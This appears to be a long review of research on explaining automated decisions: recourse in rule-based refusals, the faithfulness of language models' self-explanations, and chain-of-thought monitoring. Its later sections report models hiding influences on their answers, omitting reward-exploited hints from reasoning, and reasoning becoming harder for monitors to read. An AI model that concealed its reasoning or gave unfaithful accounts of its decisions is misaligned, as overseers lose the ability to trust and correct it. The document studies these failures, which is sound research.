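The refusal has two abductive explanations, {assets} and {home}, and one contrastive explanation, {assets, home}. Either fact alone is sufficient for the refusal, so neither is necessary. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a responsibility of 1/2, the same as the coffee agent's missing card.

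The family lacks recourse, meaning information it can act on to get a different decision. Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal while the person still asks for the same thing. By the proof above, an explanation that gives one reason can be recourse-valid only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

Holding the request fixed can make a difference. In one of the study's rule systems, a software developer can't create a group of containers (isolated programs) with certain privileges, but the rule doesn't apply to updates. Calling the request an update would avoid every violation, but the developer wanted to create something new.

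### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs and checked every possible case. Four of the systems control access to computer resources, and three decide eligibility for US public benefits. The last column gives the share of the refusals with several reasons in which no single true reason would have given recourse:

| Rule system | Refusals | With several reasons | No single reason is enough |
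|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Code repository | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Approved software sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Privileged containers | 276 | 56 | 100% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Federal student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

The code repository is the exception because all its reasons for refusal involve the user's role, so changing the role removes them together. These figures count every combination of facts equally, so they describe the rules and don't measure how often real applicants are refused for several reasons.

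Some refusals can't be reversed by anything the applicant can reasonably change, for example when one of the reasons is citizenship. This was true of 45% of the food assistance refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. The useful explanation in these cases is that no change will help, but Arunkumar V didn't measure whether language models explain this.

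### When a correct reason predicts useful advice

The study then asked 20 language models to explain the rule system's refusals, rather than decisions of their own. Each model saw the request, the refusal and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Smaller models explained 420 refusals, 210 of which had several reasons, while larger ones explained only those 210. Repeated attempts and different instructions brought the total to 141,750 explanations.

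Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V compared the result with several measures of correctness, including fidelity, which is whether the explanation includes a reason that the rule system used.

He used AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well fidelity identified the explanations that gave recourse. For the 11 smallest models, fidelity scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several. The code repository was again the exception, at 0.78. Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full still left the person refused.

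The logic predicts this pattern, so the experiment isn't independent evidence for it. The experiment does show how often models leave out the other reasons when they have been given the rules.

Another language model could check the explanations reliably only if it was asked the right question. Three models judged a sample of 2,800 explanations. When they were asked whether the reasons were true, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. When they were asked whether changing exactly the stated facts would reverse the refusal, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An organisation could use a judge like GPT-6 Luna, but it would need an exact check on some cases to find out whether its judge was good enough.

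### Which models gave recourse, and what helped

The five most advanced models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97% of cases, and those with 8 to 21 billion in 23% to 70%. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%.

All groups did worse as the reasons multiplied:

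| Number of reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row comes from only 34 refusals, in which the person would have to change 4.5 facts on average. Even if a model lists three of four independent reasons, an applicant who fixes only those three will still be refused.

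Arunkumar V also tried different instructions:

- **Name every rule that causes the refusal.** This helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models also cited more irrelevant facts.
- **Tell the person what to change.** On the three models tested, this made almost no difference.
- **Write to the person, at any length.** Nine of the 11 small models improved, but mostly because they wrote more. Ten of them still did worse than when asked for every rule.
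- **Explain every reason from a computed list.** The three models that received the list averaged 95%. They did worse when they received only the smallest set of changes that would work.

The result for computed reasons is the most useful to a designer. A program that makes the decision can also find the reasons, so a language model only has to put them into words.

Recourse validity overstates how much these explanations help, because it gives credit if *some* change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even one that the explanation doesn't suggest. When asked what the person should change, the three models proposed something specific in 81% to 86% of their explanations. Making exactly those changes reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases.

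This is a preprint by one author, and parts of it need independent checking. Language models extracted the facts from all the explanations. The author checked 200 of the explanations and reached the same verdict on recourse for 95% of them, but nobody checked the extraction of proposed changes. The rules are also simplified in that they treat facts as independent, whereas the proceeds from selling a home may put a family over the asset limit.

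No applicants took part, either. In a small additional test, six language models played the applicant and chose what to change. They chose changes that addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of attempts when given one true reason, and in 11% to 96% when given all the reasons. Real applicants might ask the agency whether there were other reasons.

### Judging whether a justification is complete

On a related question, *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that applies written rules correctly also gives all the required grounds. In the paper's example, a model rejects a claim because of a missed deadline, although a valid waiver covers the delay. It should have rejected the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Both grounds lead to rejection, so checking only the decision would not reveal the mistake.

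Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six models on four kinds of task: deciding whether a policy applies to a case, what a contract implies, how administrative rules apply, and whether basketball transactions comply with the rules. A language model extracted the reasoning stated in each response. A program then used a reference to check which rules the response used, how it judged the conditions, what evidence it cited, how it combined these, and what it decided.

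On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. The true figure may be lower, because the automatic labelling marked some complete justifications as incomplete. When people reviewed 360 responses, they found that it had correctly identified only 78.5% of the complete justifications.

Existing evaluators were also poor at making this distinction. Of the 17 that Zhao and colleagues tested, the best had an AUROC of 0.58 on correct decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.70 on all responses but only 0.53 on the correct ones, which suggests that it mostly detected wrong decisions. A model they trained on their own labels reached 0.69, but at the threshold they used, it caught only about a third of the incomplete justifications.

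A justification can be useful without being complete. The university applicant with only good grades could reverse the refusal by getting work experience, even if the explanation never mentioned the failed exam. In Arunkumar V's data, 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete. But a complete list of reasons gives no recourse to someone whose citizenship rules them out, though it may save them another application.

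### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders who turn down an application for credit to give the principal reasons. Under the official guidance, as Arunkumar V notes, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender with five independent grounds for refusal could follow this guidance and state only four, and the applicant could fix all four and still be refused. "Principal" also makes most sense for a score, in which some factors count more than others. If each of five rules is enough to refuse the application, none is more important than the rest.

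European law has moved towards requiring explanations of individual results. Arunkumar V cites a 2017 article for the view that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to know the logic of automated decisions but not to have each decision explained. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice went further in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

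The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to a contrastive explanation, but what the person learns depends on which data the company varies. If the housing agency varied one fact at a time, it would truthfully report that lower assets would have made no difference and that not owning a home would have made none either. The family would learn how to qualify only if the agency varied both facts together.

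Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including some used to assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't specify how many independent reasons the explanation must include. It is also not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Article 86 may not apply to a refusal like the one in the housing example.

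It is now less clear when the right will take practical effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it may have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

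## What language models say about their own decisions, 2023 to 2026

The language model that explained why the family couldn't have public housing was given the agency's rules, so a program could check its reasons against them. But when a language model makes the decision itself, there are usually no written rules to check its reasons against. To learn those reasons, people mostly rely on the model's self-explanation, which is its statement of why it gave an answer or took an action.

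### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model writes text in small pieces, calculating each from the text so far. Suppose one is choosing where to get coffee. It reads the three options and writes that it will go to the shop. If someone asks why, it reads the options, its choice and the question, and writes a likely continuation, such as that Ann was out and the shop has the best coffee. A BDI agent can give the same answer by looking up a failed condition and a stored preference, but the language model has no such entries. It could write the same sentence even if it had chosen the shop because the shop came first in the list.

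Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its decision, with no information about how it reached that decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that self-explanations may simply follow how people explain things in the model's training data. If so, they would sound right whether or not they accurately described how the model decided.

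Even an accurate report of a model's beliefs may not explain why it chose an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated the beliefs of agents in simple grid worlds, partly from their reports and partly from their internal activity. Individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action an agent preferred.

A designer could ask for the reasons before the decision, but this can change the decision. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. They ran the same model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning:

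| | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Reasoning first | 23.2% | 57.9% |

The assistant mostly doesn't interrupt when its reasoning is turned on, so someone who turned it on to find out why the assistant kept interrupting would get reasons from an assistant that behaves differently. Reasons written after the decision avoid this problem, but they can't have influenced the decision.

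### Narrating another agent's decision path

A language model can also explain decisions from a record that another program supplies. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, did this for two simulated rescuers, a medic and an engineer, who search a building for victims. Neural networks control such agents, so there are no readable rules. The method works as follows:

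1. It runs the agents many times and records what they observed and did.
2. It trains a decision tree to imitate them.
3. For the action in question, it extracts the path through the tree, meaning the series of tests that led to that action.
4. It gives GPT-4 the path, a description of the task and a few examples, and asks for an explanation.

In one exchange, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in a certain room. GPT-4 answers that the victim does not appear in the path, so the medic either did not observe the victim or did not factor the victim into its decision. The user can check this answer against the path, which isn't possible with a self-explanation.

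However, the path describes the tree's decision, and the tree only approximates the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, saying only that the agent "may" have used these rules. Their 32 participants significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to sentences from a template, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. Like the rankings of coffee explanations, these preferences measure what people found helpful. GPT-4 also made significantly fewer unsupported claims when it had the path than when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour, or neither. This is more relevant to faithfulness, but it shows only that GPT-4 kept to the path.

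### Hints that the explanations left out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues provided early evidence that models' explanations of their own answers can be unreliable. They added hints to questions to bias models towards a particular answer, then checked whether the explanations mentioned the hints. The models could follow a hint but give other reasons for their answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that such tests become less useful as models improve. Newer models follow the hints less often, and if a hint doesn't affect the answer, there is no influence for the explanation to omit. The model might still misreport other reasons for its answer. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in October 2025, in which the company says it has no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

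*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tested the effect of information already in the questions instead of adding a hint. A second language model rewrote questions with one concept changed, and a statistical model estimated how much each concept affected the answers. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations of answers to medical questions made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

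### Changing a factor and checking whether the model named it

Researchers can change one factor and run the decision again, as Debrief did, and then check whether the explanation named that factor:

| | The explanation names the factor | The explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the decision | A real reason, reported | A real reason, hidden |
| Changing it makes no difference | A reason that may have done nothing | Correctly left out |

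A factor in the lower left cell may still be a real reason, like the coffee agent's missing staff card. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore gave each factor two scores. They ran each altered input three times:

- necessity = the share of runs in which changing only this factor changed the decision;
- sufficiency = the share of runs in which the decision stayed the same when they kept this factor and removed the other changeable information.

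Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, used two tasks. In the first, a model chose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 invented clients, who had 18 characteristics such as age, income and financial goals. The researchers tested whether a characteristic was necessary for the choice by replacing it with the most different valid value, and whether it was sufficient by marking the other 17 as unknown.

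In the second task, a model monitored 100 prompts for risk, scoring each from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as personal data or an attempt to get round a chatbot's restrictions. The researchers deleted passages instead of replacing them, and counted a change of one point in the score as a different decision.

In both tasks, the model had to name the three factors that influenced it most, in order, from a fixed list. The instructions told it to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether the factor alone would determine the outcome. It was therefore asked for roughly what the researchers measured. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other four were the same model, GPT-5.4, at different levels of reasoning effort. These are the averages:

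| | Choosing an adviser | Monitoring prompts |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |

So in more than half of the adviser decisions, the model left out a factor that mattered more than one it named. This is still much better than guessing, because if no two factors had the same score, three drawn at random from 18 would be the strongest three only once in 816 draws. The test is also strict. It compares the highest of 15 unnamed scores with the lowest of three named ones, and with three runs per score, some of the 15 will be high by chance. The lower figures for prompts are less informative than they seem, because a model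 that has to name three factors out of three or four can leave out at most one.

Across the whole set for the adviser task, the three named factors had a mean necessity of 0.584, and the three strongest unnamed factors had a mean of 0.561. Someone who reads the explanation learns about real influences, but not that it left out others that were about as strong.

In the prompt task, models named attempts to get around restrictions more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more. An operator who counted the stated reasons would misjudge which risks most affect the monitor's scores.

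More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. The share of explanations that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting in the adviser task, and from 25% to 3% in the prompt task. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

Both scores test factors one at a time, so they can miss factors that work together. If a client's age and income matter only in combination, and a third characteristic would have led to the same adviser anyway, age and income would score low on both measures, although a model that named them might be right. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly to altered inputs, because a language model may change its answer over a missing comma, or keep its answer after the evidence is removed by falling back on general knowledge. A client with 17 unknown characteristics is also an unusual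 input, which the model may handle differently from a complete profile.

### Predicting the model's next decision

Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by using real records. Their test rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision. For example, it judges whether a patient has heart disease.
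2. The researchers find another record in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the decision and the second case, and predicts the second decision.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The first model decides the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. Because there is less to gain when predictions are already good, the researchers also divide by the share of predictions that were wrong to begin with:

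normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, the gain would be 10 percentage points and the normalised gain 33%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, the gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and some models' explanations did not help on some datasets.

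Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 continued, explaining that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which contradicts that principle. Both choices would fit a preference for saving women.

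Mayne and colleagues did not find that explanations were generally more misleading when a sensitive characteristic changed. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, but changes in sex, race and age were not. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the relevant information, rather than hide bias. Matton's results show that hidden bias does occur, so the pattern could still appear in other datasets.

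Would any sensible explanation have helped as much? To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had reached the same decision:

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
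| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect this. But the advantage is small, since explanations from a model with no access to the decision provided about nine tenths of the gain.

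### How both results can hold

Pawar and colleagues asked whether a model names the three factors that most influenced its decision. Mayne and colleagues asked whether an explanation tells an observer anything useful that they didn't already know. An explanation can leave out one of the three factors and still be informative in this sense.

Suppose a language model chooses the coffee shop and gives Ann's absence, the good coffee and the short queue as its reasons. Suppose experiments then show that Ann's absence and the coffee's quality mattered, that the queue made no difference, and that the model would have chosen the kitchen if the shop's prices had been higher. Under Pawar and colleagues' test, the explanation leaves out price, a stronger factor than the queue. It still improves predictions, because a reader can correctly infer that the model would go to Ann's office if she were in,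 but the same reader would wrongly expect it to choose the coffee shop after a price rise.

The sizes of the effects are also compatible. Even the best explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study removed only about a third of the errors, so many of the remaining errors could have come from factors the explanations left out. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always decide the same case in the same way, but repeated runs of two models suggested that this inconsistency caused only a minority of the errors. The studies also used different forms of explanation. Unlike a list of three names, a free-text explanation can show how a factor counted.

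The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness uses a substitute that rests on its own assumptions. Judgments of faithfulness can therefore change with the test, the task and the model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found such differences within a single kind of task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing.

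The negative result matters more for oversight, because an operator investigating one harmful decision needs to know whether the model's explanation of it left something out. An average gain in prediction is still a good reason to read self-explanations. Neither study tested models that had a reason to conceal how they decided, which Mayne and colleagues name as an open question.

### Why the model rejected another option

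Very few researchers have tested a language model's explanation of why it did not choose an option. Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) contains the most direct test. A model reads a question and short profiles of several candidates, and picks one. It then says which candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacks. Rastogi adds a sentence that supplies the missing fact and asks the original question again. If the model rejected the candidate because that fact was missing, adding it should make the candidate more attractive to the model.

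In Rastogi's example, the question is whether the director of the 1960 film *The Hole* or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama-3.1-8B picks *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, is that the profile doesn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then adds a sentence saying that the director died in 2010. This is not true of that film's director, but it supplies the fact that the model gave as missing. The model switches to *The Hole in the Wall*. When he instead adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model keeps its first choice.

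The stated reason therefore had some influence, at least on the second decision. But the model didn't give a much better reason to reject *The Hole in the Wall*, which was that the question never asked about it.

Across three models with four candidates per question, 25 choices moved to the rejected candidate only after the relevant sentence and seven only after the irrelevant one, a significant difference (p = .021 after correcting for multiple tests). The difference did not replicate on three other models or with six candidates. The most reliable result came from the irrelevant sentence alone. With six candidates, it moved more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Any change to the runner-up's profile may be enough to alter a close decision.

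Most choices stayed the same. In 594 questions about the order of dates, supplying the missing fact led the model to accept the candidate 59 times. This doesn't prove that the model's reasons were false in the other cases, since those candidates may have had other faults. A simpler check gives stronger evidence against the explanations. In about 32% of specific rejections, the model's explanation cited a missing fact that was in the profile.

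This preprint by one independent researcher covers six small open models, four of which belong to or derive from the same family. Rastogi acknowledges that his results don't establish whether the stated reason caused the original rejection.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find changes to a text that would change their own decisions about it. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and was then asked to edit it as little as possible so that its classification would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to check whether it did. Across ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. When a model first had to identify the evidence behind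 its decision, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the classification less often and so were less faithful explanations.

Passing this test may not require much self-knowledge, though. Turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one mainly takes knowledge of what unfavourable reviews look like, and another model could probably make the same edit.

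*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a benchmark with an agent that collects wood and meets monsters, includes questions about rejected actions, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model uses tools to investigate and explain another model's behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't test self-explanation.

### Training models to name what mattered

If a researcher can measure whether an explanation named the right factor, training can reward a model for doing so. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If someone inserts the word "secretly", the model may decide instead that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation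 of the new answer should then mention that word. Training works like this:

1. The model answers the original question and the altered one, and a program records whether the answer changed.
2. In a new context, the model sees the altered question with its answer, and writes an explanation.
3. The program checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. The model gets a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that changed the answer, or left out a word that didn't. Otherwise it gets 0.

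The reward is 1 when the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not. To evaluate the result, Cheah and colleagues calculate how strongly mentioning the insertion correlates with the insertion having changed the answer over a whole dataset, a measure from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). They made sure the insertion changed the answer in half of the cases, so a model that always or never mentions it gets a correlation of zero.

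With random inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The researchers also trained models on hints, such as that a teacher believes the answer is A, and report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. Those two figures need checking because the paper gives the same ones, to three decimal places, for a different kind of training, in which the models only answered yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The best result on new datasets, 0.691, is also the same for both kinds of training. At least one set of figures may be a copying mistake.

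Through the yes-or-no training, the models learned to detect which inserted words had changed their answers, but they often still wrote in their explanations that those words had no effect. This suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

Training transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion, random words and hints. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, but training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A company that trained a model to report hints could not assume that it would report other influences.

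The method has other risks:

- **Shorter explanations.** The trained models wrote less, particularly when they did not mention the insertion. This avoids false mentions but may leave out context that a person needs.
- **Outdated labels.** The program recorded which insertions mattered before training and did not update these labels. If training changes the model's decisions, it may reward the model for reporting influences that it no longer has. Part of the improvement could also come from decisions shifting to fit the labels.
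- **Unmeasured side effects.** Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models got worse at answering the questions, and warn that training might affect how well their confidence matches their accuracy.
- **A narrow target.** The reward covers one inserted word or hint. An explanation can earn it while saying nothing true about the rest of the decision.

Other experiments suggest that models can learn to report on themselves more broadly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to choose between options by giving each attribute a weight, much like the coffee agent that adds up points. The researchers compared the weights the models stated with the weights calculated from their choices. The models learned to state their weights accurately without being trained to do so, but much later in training than they learned to make the choices. A newly trained agent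 could therefore make good choices before it can explain them accurately.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of a neuron. Changing those signals during training made the reports more accurate. The skill carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

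### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations are questionable as accounts of a decision, and propose also judging them by whether they help people decide and act well, which they call actionability. For example, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then make the diagnosis. The doctor can check each point against the patient's records, so it matters less whether the model relied on that point.

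They think people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they don't offer actionability as a replacement for faithfulness. They cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Asking people whether an explanation was useful would therefore be a poor test. They consider self-explanations insufficient for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings without other monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

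Better tests would measure what happens when someone acts on an explanation, as the experiment on public housing did for refusals. Pawar and colleagues' results give a rough idea of this for a model's own decisions. Changing the factor that a model named first led to a different adviser about 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the factor it named third. Those figures are probably too high for real clients, because the researchers changed each characteristic as far as possible, and a client can't do that with a characteristic such as age.

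## Written reasoning as a record of decisions, 2025 to 2026

A language model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so that text can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterward. Reasoning models, which developers train to write such text at length, may produce pages of it for one decision, including options they consider and drop. The text resembles the record that MYCIN kept in its history tree, or that a BDI agent keeps in its log, but it is produced differently. MYCIN added an entry because a rule had succeeded or failed, while a language model writes its reasoning as it writes any other text and can use information that never appears in that reasoning.

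### What the reasoning leaves out

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, ranging from a suggested answer to information obtained unethically. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on more models.

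Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with and without hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates are approximate, because three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

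A model may also mention some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A reader could have found most of the bad influences this way, but would have been misled about how the model solved a puzzle.

Reasoning models usually separate their reasoning from the answer, and the answer leaves out more. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information, though they could also omit it to keep the answer short. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when models acknowledged a misleading hint's influence in their reasoning, they left it out of the answer 55.4% of the time, and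 two of the models did so more than 90% of the time. In another 11.8% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint in neither text.

### Why the text is still evidence

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want automated monitors to read models' reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, and they give two reasons why this can work.

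Models write out their reasoning partly because they need to on hard tasks. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which calculates each piece of text in a fixed number of layers. Results can pass from earlier layers to later ones, but a model can return a late result to an early layer only by writing it down and reading it again. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to, although this is only a habit.

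A model could probably choose between a kitchen, an office and a shop without writing anything. Any reasons it writes for such a choice are habitual and may have little to do with the result. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model made a long plan than of how it made a simple choice. Even for a long plan, the model may write down innocent steps and leave out the revealing ones. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail both on tasks that require written reasoning and on tasks that do not.

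Korbak and colleagues also call this opportunity fragile. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct results, so the reasoning can include things a polished answer would omit. But more of this training could make the text drift from readable English. Rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive could make it less faithful, and new designs may let models reason at length without text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

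*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains why brevity has a cost: a short text can keep everything the model needs for its task and lose what a monitor needs. The paper proposes training models to increase this quantity, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought, A the output and H the remaining uncertainty:

I(C; A | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, C)

An agent given the same prompt many times might go to the shop on half the runs and to the kitchen on the other half. Reasoning that criticises the kitchen's coffee only on the runs that end at the shop removes all uncertainty about where the agent will go, while reasoning that lists the same advantages of both places every time removes none. Training on this measure of how much uncertainty the reasoning removes helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

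Predicting the choice is not enough for a faithful record, however. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements:

- **Sufficiency.** The text contains the information needed for the answer.
- **Completeness.** Once someone has the text, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity.** The text helps to produce the answer, rather than merely accompanying it.

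A text can meet one requirement and fail another. If a model chose the shop immediately and then wrote a good argument for it, the argument would be sufficient but not necessary. Completeness also needs a careful test, because a final sentence such as "so I'll go to the shop" determines the answer by itself. The prompt can then add nothing, whatever made the model choose the shop.

### Finding the sentences that mattered

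A long reasoning text has the same problem as a rule trace, in that it doesn't show which steps made a difference. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, look for them by running the model again, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they proceed as follows:

1. They keep the reasoning up to and including S, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
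2. They cut the reasoning just before S and let the model continue 100 times from there, so that it writes a new sentence in place of S.
3. From this second set, they keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning from S.
4. They compare the answers from the two sets.

Let p(a) be the share of runs with S that end in answer a, and p′(a) the share of the runs kept in step 3. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

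importance(S) = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a)), summed over all answers a

As an invented example, suppose a language model has to choose between the shop and the kitchen, and writes "The kitchen's coffee isn't worth drinking." After this sentence, 90 of 100 runs end at the shop. When the researchers cut the text before it, 60 of the new runs continue with a different thought, and 24 of those 60 end at the shop. So the shop's share is 0.9 with the sentence and 0.4 without it:

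0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) = −0.324 + 1.075 = 0.751

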